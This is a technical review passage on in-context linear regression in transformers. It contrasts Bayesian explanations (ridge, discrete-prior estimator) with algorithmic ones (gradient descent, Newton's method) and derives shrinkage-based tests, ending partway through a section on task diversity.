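# Tests that separate Bayesian from algorithmic accounts of in-context regression in transformers

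## The regression task and the competing accounts

In-context regression is an artificial task used to study transformers, the neural network design behind today's large language models. The network receives a prompt containing a few inputs with their labels, followed by one more input, and must predict its label. The network's weights do not change as it predicts, so anything it learns about the relation between inputs and labels must come from the prompt. Language models show a looser form of this ability, called in-context learning. For example, a model given two French words with their English translations will translate a third.

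In linear regression experiments, researchers choose the distribution that generates the data, so they can work out the ideal response to a prompt with textbook statistics. They can't do this for language, because nobody can write down the distribution that the training text came from. Regression therefore lets them compare a trained network with exact candidates for the rule it follows. On one account, the network performs Bayesian inference, learning a prior over possible problems during training and updating it on the examples in the prompt. On the other, it runs a standard method such as least squares, gradient descent or Newton's method. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) sorts the literature under these two headings, the "Bayesian view" and the "algorithmic view". The two accounts often predict the same outputs on ordinary training data,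 so low error does little to distinguish them. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that good average loss alone cannot establish Bayesian behaviour.

### One prompt, and how a network trains on many

With two-dimensional inputs, a prompt might give the input (1, 0) with label 2, the input (0, 1) with label −1, and then the input (3, 1) with no label. If each label is w·x, where x is the input and w is a hidden weight vector, the two examples imply that w = (2, −1), and the missing label is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The vector w defines the task and changes with each prompt, so remembering it from one prompt does not help with the next.

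Without the second example, any vector (2, c) fits the remaining data, whatever the number c. The prompt no longer determines the answer, so the prediction also depends on assumptions built into the predictor. The same is true when the labels contain noise, because no finite set of noisy examples determines w exactly.

The standard version of the experiment comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Their inputs had 20 coordinates, each from a standard normal distribution. The weight vector came from the same distribution, and the labels were exact. For every training sequence they drew one new w and a run of new inputs, computed the labels, and had a 12-layer transformer of about 9.5 million parameters read the pairs in order. At each input the network predicted the label from the pairs before it. Training minimised the average squared error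 over all positions:

(1/K) Σₖ (f(Sₖ) − yₖ)²

K is the number of inputs in the sequence, Sₖ is everything in the sequence up to and including the k-th input, and f(Sₖ) is the network's prediction of the label yₖ. Each sequence therefore contains K regression problems with the same w, and the number of examples available rises from 0 in the first to K − 1 in the last. Training used 32 million different weight vectors over 500,000 steps.

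Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, later added Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 to the labels and, more importantly, limited the number of training tasks. They drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian once, before training, and every training sequence used one of those M vectors with new inputs and new noise. M is the task diversity. The pretraining prior is the finite list of M vectors, and the population prior is the Gaussian they were drawn from. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, the two priors are the same because each sequence gets a new draw from the Gaussian.

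### The estimators

The n example inputs in a prompt form the rows of a matrix X, and their labels form a vector y. Each method below computes a weight vector ŵ from X and y and predicts ŵ·x as the label of the query x.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) takes the weights with the smallest squared error on the prompt:

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. When many weight vectors fit equally well, the formula gives the shortest. For the prompt with one example left, the shortest is (2, 0).

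Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the weights. It minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², and the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

A larger λ pulls the weights harder towards zero, and as λ shrinks to nothing the solution approaches OLS.

Gradient descent (GD) gets to the OLS answer by small corrections. It starts from w₀ = 0 and repeats

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xwₜ)

where η is a small step size. The vector y − Xwₜ holds the current errors on the examples, and the step moves the weights in the direction that reduces them fastest. Each step adds a combination of the example inputs and nothing else, so a run from zero ends at the shortest of the fitting vectors, as OLS does. The wait can be long. It depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is high when the inputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Fu, Chen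 and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, give the number of steps needed for an error of ε as proportional to κ log(1/ε).

Iterative Newton works on the inverse instead. Write S for XᵀX, start from B₀ = αS with a small enough positive α, and repeat

Bₜ₊₁ = 2Bₜ − BₜSBₜ,  ŵₜ = BₜXᵀy

The matrix Bₜ is a running approximation to the inverse of S. Inverting a single number shows why it converges quickly. For the inverse of 4, starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, approaching 0.25. The relative error squares at every step, so it shrinks very quickly once it is small. According to Fu and colleagues, the method needs about log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, exponentially fewer than GD.

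The discrete-prior estimator is the odd one out, because it needs information that is not in the prompt. Call the M training tasks v₁, v₂ and so on. The estimator is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xvᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance and the pᵢ add up to one. A training task that fits the examples well gets nearly all the weight, and one that fits badly gets almost none. Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE; elsewhere it goes by the name of the memorizing predictor. To compute it, a network would have to carry the list of tasks, or something equivalent, in its own weights.

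A transformer outputs only a number, not a weight estimate ŵ. To compare its weights with those from these methods, researchers fix one prompt, collect the network's predictions on many queries, and fit a linear function to them. The fitted coefficients are the network's implied weights.

### Why the posterior mean is the target of training

A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior over tasks and reweights each task by the probability it gives to the examples, which yields the posterior. It then averages the tasks' predictions with those weights. The resulting distribution of the next label is the posterior predictive, and its mean is the best possible answer under squared error. To see this, fix a prompt S and suppose the prediction is some number c. Then

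E[(y − c)² | S] = Var(y | S) + (E[y | S] − c)²

The variance does not depend on c. The other term is zero when c equals the posterior mean, E[y | S], and positive otherwise. This holds for each prompt, so it also holds on average. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build their theory on an averaged form of this identity. They split the network's error into a posterior variance, which no network can remove, and a "Bayes gap", the mean squared distance between the network's predictions and those of the Bayesian predictor.

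Training therefore pushes a network towards the posterior mean under the pretraining prior, because the training sequences come from that prior. For a finite list of equally likely tasks with Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule gives exactly the weights pᵢ above, and the posterior mean is the discrete-prior estimator.

For a Gaussian prior the answer is ridge regression. Suppose each coordinate of w has mean zero and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density of w is

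−‖y − Xw‖² / 2σ² − ‖w‖² / 2τ²

Multiplying the log posterior by −2σ² gives, up to an additive constant, ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, the w that minimizes the ridge objective. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) use this correspondence in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* and note that the Bayesian predictor becomes OLS as the noise goes to zero. In the noiseless experiment of Garg and colleagues, then, "the network does least squares" and "the network predicts like a Bayesian" describe the same formula.

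### Four claims

Much of the argument in this field comes from running together claims that need separate evidence. There are four:

- The network matches the Bayesian predictor for its pretraining prior (the pretraining-prior claim).
- It matches the Bayesian predictor for the population prior, including on tasks that were never on the training list (the population-prior claim).
- It carries out a particular method step by step, such as GD or iterative Newton (the procedure claim).
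- It does none of these in general, and merely approximates them on the training support, the set of prompts that training could have produced (the local-approximation claim).

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, make the most direct empirical case for the pretraining-prior claim. They argue that large enough transformers mimic the Bayesian predictor at every prompt length wherever one can compute it, though they also study departures from it. Wakayama and Suzuki support the claim theoretically with a bound on the Bayes gap that shrinks as training prompts become more numerous and longer. Their theorem is narrower than their title suggests, because it concerns a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, and it assumes bounded inputs and bounded task functions, which excludes Gaussian data.

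Raventós and colleagues defend the pretraining-prior claim for small M and the population-prior claim for large M, where the network comes to resemble ridge regression even though the discrete-prior estimator would have a lower training loss. They call this behaviour "non-Bayesian", which has caused some confusion, because they mean non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ridge predictor as Bayesian with a continuous prior. The choice of label does not affect any claim about the network. Wurgaft and colleagues also take a position between the two claims, modelling the network's output as a weighted average of the two Bayesian predictors. The weights shift over training according to how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is.

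For the procedure claim, the best-known statement is the hypothesis of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It rests on a neat piece of algebra. One GD step from zero gives the weights (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query x is

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Attention, which combines information across positions in a transformer layer, can compute this sum directly without its usual softmax normalisation. The layer takes the inner product of the query with each example input, then adds up the labels weighted by these products. It can also subtract the step's contribution to the prediction from each example's label, so that the next layer can take a further step on the remaining errors. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that training produces such weights, but they expect their results on simplified, attention-only networks to explain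 only part of what full transformers do.

Fu and colleagues agree that the computation proceeds layer by layer, but argue that the method is iterative Newton. They prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k layers plus a fixed number of extra ones. Akyürek and colleagues propose the broader hypothesis that transformers implicitly implement standard learning algorithms, without committing to one. They construct a transformer that takes a GD step, and another that updates a ridge solution for a single new example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the idea more generally, treating depth as computation time and successive layers as able to implement successive optimisation steps. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but whether training produces them is an empirical question.

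Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, support the local-approximation claim. They argue that OLS, GD and similar rules cannot explain how these networks generalise, because they succeed only on prompts similar to those they trained on. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) makes the same argument about GD, since a network running GD should be able to handle unfamiliar regression targets.

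### What a network computes and how it computes it

The two claims about priors concern the function from prompts to predictions, while the procedure claim concerns the steps that compute those predictions. Different procedures can produce the same predictions, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps.

GD on the ridge objective makes the point exactly. Each step is

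wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η[(XᵀX + λI)wₜ − Xᵀy]

Let eₜ be the error, wₜ minus the ridge solution. Substituting gives eₜ₊₁ = (I − η(XᵀX + λI))eₜ. If η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI, this matrix shrinks every vector, and eₜ goes to zero. When λ = σ²/τ², gradient descent converges to the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior, although none of its steps involves a probability. Replacing S with XᵀX + λI makes iterative Newton converge to the same solution. So a single network can both run gradient descent and compute the Bayesian answer. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) uses this connection to prove that transformers constructed to approximate ridge regression predict almost as well as the Bayesian predictor. Hill and colleagues, though sceptical about named algorithms, note that gradient training with Gaussian noise on the inputs can also be equivalent to ridge.

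Several authors draw this distinction. Akyürek and colleagues borrow David Marr's levels of analysis, and treat whether predictions agree as a separate question from which quantities the network computes to make them. Wurgaft and colleagues distinguish accounts of what strategy a model follows, when it does so and how it implements the strategy. In their review *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) call the Bayesian reading complementary to the view that transformers learn to run learning algorithms.

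It is easy to confuse claims about a network's outputs with claims about the algorithm it runs. *Transformers as Statisticians* describes a network trained on several families of tasks as selecting an algorithm to suit the prompt. Panwar and colleagues reply that no selection is needed, because the Bayesian prediction for a mixture is already an average of the predictions for each family, weighted by the families' posterior probabilities. As examples accumulate, one family's weight approaches 1. Their reply shows that a selection step is unnecessary to explain the outputs, but not whether the network contains one.

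Claims about the procedure a transformer uses are not fully separate from claims about the function it computes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and an iterative method that stops after a dozen steps computes a different function from the one it would reach in the limit. A claim about the procedure therefore has implications for the final predictions as well as for the intermediate layers. These implications are greater for gradient descent than for Newton's method because gradient descent converges more slowly.

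### Which claims compete

The pretraining-prior and population-prior claims differ only when M, the number of distinct pretraining tasks, is finite. If every training sequence gets a new Gaussian task, the claims are identical, and no result from such a network can favour either. As M grows, the discrete-prior estimator approaches ridge regression, so the claims are easiest to tell apart at small and moderate M.

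GD and iterative Newton are different procedures that reach the same end point, and neither inherently conflicts with the population-prior claim. When the labels are noisy, either method run to completion without a penalty gives OLS, while the Bayesian answer is ridge. Adding the ridge penalty removes this difference.

The pretraining-prior claim at small M conflicts with the procedure claim in its usual forms. The discrete-prior estimator depends on a stored list of tasks, and no number of GD or Newton steps on the prompt's squared error will recover that list. A network could use some other step-by-step procedure to score the stored tasks and average them, but that would be neither the GD that von Oswald and colleagues propose nor the Newton's method that Fu and colleagues propose.

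The local-approximation claim contradicts any procedure claim taken literally, because OLS, GD and Newton apply the same arithmetic to every prompt. Whether it contradicts a Bayesian claim depends on how strong that claim is. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, describe the exact posterior predictive as an idealised limit that requires unlimited data, sufficient capacity and perfect optimisation, and they treat any actual network as an approximation to it. Training favours a good approximation only on prompts likely enough to affect the loss. The local-approximation claim is therefore compatible with the claim that the network is close to the Bayesian predictor on average over such prompts, but not with the stronger claim that it applies the Bayesian formula to every prompt. Failure on unfamiliar inputs is evidence against only the stronger claim.

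## Which predictions differ between the accounts

OLS, ridge regression, GD and iterative Newton all compute their weights from the same two quantities, XᵀX and Xᵀy. They differ in how far they move the weights from zero towards the OLS solution. This difference is easy to see along each eigenvector of XᵀX, where every method reduces to a formula for a single number.

### Shrinkage along one direction

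Let v be an eigenvector of length one, with eigenvalue s. The value of s is the sum of the squared components of the example inputs along v. A large s means that the prompt holds a lot of information about the task in that direction, and s = 0 means that it holds none. Along v, the OLS equation XᵀXŵ = Xᵀy becomes s(v·ŵ) = v·Xᵀy, so for positive s the OLS weights have the component

c = (v·Xᵀy) / s

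The other methods give fc, where f is a shrinkage factor that depends on s. For OLS itself, f = 1.

Ridge solves (XᵀX + λI)ŵ = Xᵀy. Along v this becomes (s + λ)(v·ŵ) = sc, so f = s/(s + λ).

For GD, let η now be the step size including the division by n, and let aₜ be the component of the weights along v after t steps. The update is aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + ηs(c − aₜ), which multiplies the remaining gap c − aₜ by 1 − ηs. The gap starts at c, so after k steps f = 1 − (1 − ηs)^k.

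Newton's running estimate of the inverse becomes a number bₜ that starts at αs, follows bₜ₊₁ = 2bₜ − sbₜ² and approaches 1/s. Rearranging gives 1 − sbₜ₊₁ = (1 − sbₜ)², so each step squares the relative error, 1 − sbₜ. This error starts at 1 − αs², so after j steps f = 1 − (1 − αs²)^(2^j).

This example uses a prompt with eigenvalues 10 and 1, and λ = 0.25, which is the Bayesian penalty for the noise variance of 0.25 and unit-variance weights that Raventós and colleagues use. In the last column, the weaker eigenvalue is 0.25 instead of 1.

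| Method | Factor f | s = 10 | s = 1 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | s/(s + λ) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| GD, η = 0.1, 15 steps | 1 − (1 − ηs)^k | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Newton, α = 0.01, 7 steps | 1 − (1 − αs²)^(2^j) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Newton, α = 0.01, 8 steps | 1 − (1 − αs²)^(2^j) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.15 |

Ridge and GD make nearly the same predictions on the original prompt. Along the weak direction, the factor is 0.80 for ridge and 0.794 for GD, a difference too small for any realistic experiment on a trained network to detect. When the eigenvalue drops to 0.25, the factors are 0.50 for ridge and 0.32 for GD.

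The match at s = 1 was close because the number of steps was chosen to make it so. Matching ridge takes about 15 steps at s = 1 and about 27 at s = 0.25, so a single run, which can stop only once, cannot match ridge at both. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) makes the general point that an exact match with ridge needs a separate stopping time for each direction. Newton's method also has a free setting, α. With α = 0.01 it jumps from 0.72 to 0.92, skipping 0.80, but with α = 0.0125 it reaches 0.80 at step 7. Testing a single eigenvalue therefore cannot rule out a method whose settings are free.

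Two eigenvalues can. Solving f = s/(s + q) for q gives the penalty that ridge would need in order to produce a given factor:

q = s(1 − f)/f

For ridge, q equals λ at every eigenvalue. For GD after 15 steps, it is 0.26 at s = 1 and 0.54 at s = 0.25. For Newton after 7 steps, it rises from 0.38 to 3.0. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves a general result for GD that, with a small enough step size, each iterate exactly solves a ridge-type problem whose penalty depends on the inputs. Early-stopped GD is therefore the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior that changes with the inputs in the prompt. The standard experiments draw w independently of the inputs, so their priors over tasks cannot change in this way.

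A transformer might learn a different step size in every layer, which turns the GD factor into 1 − (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s)…, but GD still does not match ridge. Because 1 − 4a is at most (1 − a)⁴ for any a up to 1, if GD leaves half the gap at s = 0.25, it leaves at most a sixteenth at s = 1, provided no step overshoots. If ridge leaves half the gap at s = 0.25, it leaves a fifth at s = 1.

GD and Newton also differ in how many extra steps they need in directions with small eigenvalues. While f is small, it is roughly proportional to kηs after k steps of GD and to 2^jαs² after j steps of Newton. If the eigenvalue s is divided by four, GD needs about four times as many steps to reach the same f, while Newton needs only four additional steps.

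All this concerns methods that stop early and have no penalty of their own. GD on the ridge objective has the factor

f = [s/(s + λ)] × [1 − (1 − η(s + λ))^k]

The second bracket approaches 1 as k grows, leaving only the ridge factor. After convergence, one could identify the procedure only from the network's intermediate layers.

Prompts with small eigenvalues are the most useful for telling ridge from OLS. With random inputs, small eigenvalues are common when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, because the examples then usually cover some direction poorly. With many more examples than dimensions, all the eigenvalues are large and ridge is nearly the same as OLS.

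### What a change in noise predicts

Suppose a network trained at noise variance 0.25 receives prompts with noise variance 1. The best penalty λ rises from 0.25 to 1, and the best factor at s = 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A Bayesian predictor that assumes the training noise variance keeps λ at 0.25 whatever the labels in the prompt are. Its uncertainty does not respond to the labels either if the prior and noise are Gaussian, because the posterior covariance then does not depend on the observed data. *How many samples are needed to reliably approximate the best linear estimator* (2021) gives this standard result.

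The cost of the wrong penalty is easy to work out. For prior variance τ² and true noise variance σ², the expected squared error along one direction is

(1 − f)²τ² + f²σ²/s

When s = 1 and the noise is at the higher level, a predictor that keeps f = 0.80 has an error of 0.68. The best factor gives an error of 0.50, and OLS gives an error of 1.

A Bayesian predictor adapts to the noise level only if its prior covers several noise levels. If training mixed variances of 0.25 and 1, the posterior mean is an average of the ridge solutions with λ = 0.25 and λ = 1, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two noise levels. These probabilities depend on how widely the labels scatter. With few examples, the scatter gives little evidence about the noise level, so the weights stay close to the prior probabilities.

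A ridge regression algorithm that makes no use of probabilities can also keep λ fixed, or it can adapt λ by fitting ridge with several penalties on some of the examples and keeping the penalty that best predicts the others. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes earlier work showing that transformers can select a ridge penalty by validation error in this way. A test with mismatched noise can therefore establish whether λ adapts, but neither result would distinguish ridge "as inference" from ridge "as algorithm".

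It is also a poor way to separate ridge from early-stopped GD, whose factor depends on η, k and s but not on the noise. In the example, at s = 1 and the higher noise level, GD's error is 0.67 and ridge's is 0.68.

The discrete-prior estimator also keeps its assumed noise level, but the effect is different. If the assumed σ² is a quarter of the true value, the likelihood ratio between any two tasks is the fourth power of the correct ratio. Evidence that should favor one task by 2 to 1 then favors it by 16 to 1, so the estimator settles on a single training task too early.

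### Linearity in the labels and in the query

For OLS, ridge, GD and Newton, the prediction for a query x is the sum of f × c × (v·x) over the eigenvectors v. Each factor f depends only on the inputs and fixed settings, and each c is linear in the labels, so doubling every label doubles the prediction. If two prompts share their inputs, adding their labels adds their predictions. The prediction is also linear in the query, because it equals ŵ·x.

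The discrete-prior estimator is linear in the query for the same reason, but not in the labels. A one-dimensional case shows how large the difference can be. Let the training list contain only the weights 1 and −1, let the noise variance be 0.25, and give the predictor a single example with input 1 and label y. The two likelihoods are proportional to exp(−2(y − 1)²) and exp(−2(y + 1)²), and averaging the two weights gives

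ŵ = tanh(4y)

A Gaussian prior with the same mean and variance as this list gives the ridge estimate, ŵ = 0.8y. For labels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, ridge returns 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64, while the discrete-prior estimator returns 0.66, 0.92 and 0.997. The ridge estimate is proportional to the label, but the discrete-prior estimate cannot exceed 1 because it is an average of the listed tasks, the largest of which is 1.

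Linearity in the labels is not enough to show that a network is running an algorithm rather than Bayesian inference, even though least squares is linear in the labels and the memorising predictor is not. *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (Barnes, Dytso and colleagues, 2024) explains that when an unknown vector is observed with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is linear in the observations only if the prior is Gaussian. *The Vector Poisson Channel* (2020) states a version with a matrix between the unknown and the observations, as in regression. If a network is Bayesian, linearity in the labels therefore implies that its prior is Gaussian, but if it is not Bayesian, it could be using any of the linear methods.

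We should not expect a trained network to be perfectly linear, but Barnes and colleagues also cite earlier stability results showing that if the posterior mean is close to linear, the prior must be close to Gaussian. A long list of Gaussian draws resembles the Gaussian, so a linearity test has the most power when M, the number of draws, is small.

Their theorem implies that, with noisy labels, OLS is not the posterior mean under any proper prior. A shrinkage factor of exactly 1 would require infinite prior variance, which no proper probability distribution has. If a network showed no shrinkage on noisy prompts in directions with small positive eigenvalues, this would be evidence against both Bayesian claims and for plain least squares. With noiseless labels, the same finding would not be evidence either way, because the posterior mean is then OLS.

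The accounts also give the same prediction when the query is orthogonal to every example input. Minimum-norm OLS, ridge, GD from zero and Newton all produce weights that are linear combinations of the example inputs, so each method predicts exactly 0. Bayesian inference also predicts 0 under the Gaussian prior that Garg and colleagues used in training. Their transformer's predictions were close to 0 in this test, so the result does not favour any of these methods over the others.

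The prediction changes when the training tasks come from a finite list of weight vectors. Suppose the list contains (2, −1) and (−1, 3), and the prompt has one example, the input (1, 0) with label 2. The vector (2, −1) fits this example perfectly and (−1, 3) fits it badly, so the discrete-prior estimator predicts about −1 for the query (0, 1), even though the example has no component in that direction. A network that does this must have stored information about its training tasks.

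### Longer prompts and larger inputs

With standard normal inputs, every eigenvalue s of XᵀX grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of examples. The ridge factor s/(s + λ) therefore approaches 1, and the predictor recovers the task. GD with a fixed number of steps does not recover it. If the step size is divided by n, the products ηs settle at a constant, and in the example with 15 steps the factor stays near 0.79 however long the prompt is. Without the division, ηs eventually passes 2 and GD diverges. The discrete-prior estimator converges on the listed task closest to the true one, so its error on a new task levels off at a value that depends on the distance between the two tasks.

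Fixed-step methods can diverge when the inputs are scaled up. Doubling every input in the prompt multiplies the eigenvalues by four, so the eigenvalue for the strong direction in the example rises from s = 10 to s = 40. Then 1 − ηs = −3, and the GD factor after 15 steps is about 14 million. Newton with α = 0.01 diverges once inputs grow by a fifth, because it converges only when αs² is below 2. OLS and ridge have no such limit on input scale.

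Scaling only the labels has a milder effect. Without noise, multiplying the labels by 10 multiplies the errors of any method that is linear in the labels by 10, and its squared error by 100.

### Two measures of agreement

Comparing a network's error with that of a candidate method is the simplest test, but a weak one, because different methods can have similar errors. Ali and colleagues prove that the expected error of optimally tuned GD, in the limit of very small steps, is at most 1.22 times that of optimally tuned ridge. In the worked example at s = 0.25, factors as different as 0.50 and 0.32 give errors of 0.50 and 0.57.

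Akyürek and colleagues therefore compare predictions directly. Their squared prediction difference between methods A and B is

SPD(A, B) = E[(A(D, x) − B(D, x))²]

where A(D, x) is the prediction of method A for query x after prompt D, and the average runs over prompts and queries. Raventós and colleagues use the same quantity, averaged over positions in the sequence and divided by the number of input dimensions. The other measure compares implied weights:

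ILWD(A, B) = E[‖ŵ_A − ŵ_B‖²]

This is the implied linear weight difference, where ŵ_A stands for the implied weights of A.

When queries are standard normal and independent of the prompt, the SPD and ILWD are equal if both predictors are linear in the query. A trained network's predictions may not be linear, in which case they consist of a fitted linear part and a remainder. The SPD between the network and a linear method then equals the ILWD plus the mean square of the remainder, so SPD minus ILWD measures how far the network departs from linearity.

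If the reference is the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution and the test prompts come from that distribution, SPD contains the same information as the loss. The identity in the previous section implies that a predictor's excess error over the posterior mean equals its mean squared distance from the posterior mean. The example confirms this, since the GD and ridge errors at s = 0.25 differ by 0.068, which is also the mean squared difference between their weights. SPD adds information when the reference is another method or the test prompts come from a different distribution.

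Fu and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare vectors of prediction errors and to compare implied weights. This measure does not depend on the vectors' lengths. On a prompt whose eigenvalues are all equal, ridge and OLS weights point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 even if ridge shrinks the weights by half. Fu and colleagues report that ordinary distance leads to the same observations in their experiments, which are mostly noiseless, but the choice of measure would matter for a test of shrinkage. They also choose, for each layer, the number of steps that gives the best match. A high similarity after such a choice is weak evidence by itself, for the same reason that evidence from a single eigenvalue is weak. How the chosen number changes from layer to layer is better evidence.

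Both measures compare point predictions, so they cannot separate two priors that share a posterior mean.

### What failure outside the training support can refute

Hill and colleagues argue that the networks do not implement ordinary least squares (OLS) or gradient descent. Their evidence is that networks trained on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space failed on inputs from outside that subspace. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a network applies the OLS formula to every prompt.

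A network's behavior on prompts outside the training distribution does not show what it does on familiar prompts. Two functions that agree on the training support have the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that is also correct elsewhere. A network could closely match ridge regression on prompts like those in training and make badly wrong predictions on other prompts.

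The predictions depend on whether the training distribution restricted the inputs or the weight vectors. Hill and colleagues ran both versions and treat them as yielding the same insights, but the logic differs. If all training tasks lie in a subspace, the prior has no variance outside it, so the Bayesian predictor's predictions leave out any component of the task outside the subspace, however many examples are given. The pretraining-prior claim therefore predicts the failure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified attention model, showing that the model that is optimal for tasks in one subspace still errs outside it with unlimited examples. That optimal model performs a form of gradient descent with a learned matrix in place of the step size, so a procedure claim is also compatible with the failure if it allows such a matrix.

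If the inputs are restricted to a subspace instead, the training labels depend only on the part of w inside it, so the data don't determine what to predict for inputs outside it. The formula for the full Gaussian prior does give a prediction for those inputs. A network that fails on them does not apply that formula everywhere, but the failure doesn't show how well it approximates the posterior mean on inputs like those it trained on.

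Some failures are ones that a named procedure would also produce. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* argues that a network running GD should be robust, and reports in support that scaling the inputs tenfold raised a transformer's squared error by a factor of 10⁸. The experiment concerned unfamiliar regression targets. Scaling only the targets would raise the squared error of any method whose predictions are linear in the labels by a factor of 100, so by that standard 10⁸ is strong evidence against GD. But GD with a fixed step size can itself diverge when the example inputs grow, so it is wrong to expect robustness to that change. A transformer's errors should be compared with those the procedure would make under the same change, rather than with perfect performance.

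Von Oswald and colleagues tuned GD's step size, along with a setting for a variant that also transforms the inputs. They then compared these methods with their trained networks while changing the range of the inputs and the scale of the weight vectors. Averaged over 10,000 tasks, the losses of the networks and the tuned methods remained similar on scales absent from training, though the match worsened for deeper networks. This agreement supports a claim about the networks' procedure more than agreement on training prompts does, because the training loss did not enforce it. Comparing individual predictions as well as average losses would make the evidence stronger. The simplified architecture also leaves fewer ways for a network to depart from GD.

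Gaussian inputs and weights have unbounded support, so any finite scale is possible in principle. But in 20 dimensions, a standard normal weight vector has a squared length of about 20, with a standard deviation of about 6. A vector ten times longer than usual has a squared length of about 2,000. No training run will ever include such a vector, so prompts generated from it are effectively outside the support.

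A mismatch on ordinary prompts counts more heavily against a claim. Hill and colleagues found one on noiseless prompts with more examples than dimensions, where the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. This rules out exact OLS as the transformer's method on those prompts. But the error of their ridge baseline was also several orders of magnitude higher than that of OLS, so the gap is not evidence against a method with a small penalty.

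### Predictions for each test

The table below treats the two prior claims and the procedure claim as formulas that apply to every prompt. The prior claims assume the noise level used in training, and the procedure claim assumes a fixed number of steps with no penalty term.

| Change or measurement | Pretraining prior (discrete-prior estimator) | Population prior (ridge) | Procedure (GD or Newton) | Local approximation |
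|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task absent from the training list | Weights stay within the range of the list; error remains with many examples | About as accurate as on listed tasks | About as accurate as on listed tasks | Accurate only if the prompt resembles training prompts |
| More label noise | Settles on one listed task too early | λ stays the same | Factors stay the same | Accuracy not assured far from the training noise |
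| Labels ten times larger | Predictions stay within the range of the list | Predictions ten times larger | Predictions ten times larger | No fixed prediction |
| Prompt longer than in training | Converges on the nearest listed task | Converges on the true task | Shrinkage levels off, or the method diverges, depending on how steps scale | No fixed prediction |
| Estimates read from successive layers | No prediction | No prediction | Factors follow the GD or Newton formula | No prediction |
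| Inputs in unfamiliar directions | Applies the listed weights there too | Same formula, no special difficulty | Same formula, if steps remain small enough | Failure likely |
| Implied posterior over tasks | Probability only on listed tasks | Gaussian, with a spread that does not depend on the labels | No prediction, since the method gives a single estimate | Close to the Bayesian answer on familiar prompts only |

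## Tests that change the distribution of tasks

Raventós and colleagues built their experiment on the fact that the discrete-prior estimator does badly on tasks absent from its training list, while ridge regression does not. Their tasks had 8 dimensions, each sequence held 16 examples, and the label noise had variance 0.25. The main network was an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer. It was trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, a total of 128 million sequences regardless of the number of tasks M. That is two million sequences per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 with 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks.

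They tested every network on new prompts from its training tasks, where the discrete-prior estimator has the lowest possible error, and on new tasks from the Gaussian, where ridge has the lowest. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the discrete-prior estimator on training tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, their errors moved away from that estimator's and towards ridge's on both kinds of prompt, until they did much better than the discrete-prior estimator on new tasks and somewhat worse on training tasks. The pretraining-prior claim therefore holds only for the short lists of tasks, at least for networks trained this long.

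### Why extra training data is the telling evidence

The pretraining-prior claim could still hold if the networks with long task lists were undertrained. A longer list takes longer to learn, and each task on it gets fewer sequences, so these networks may still have been approaching the discrete-prior estimator when training ended. If so, more sequences per task should bring a network closer to that estimator at every M.

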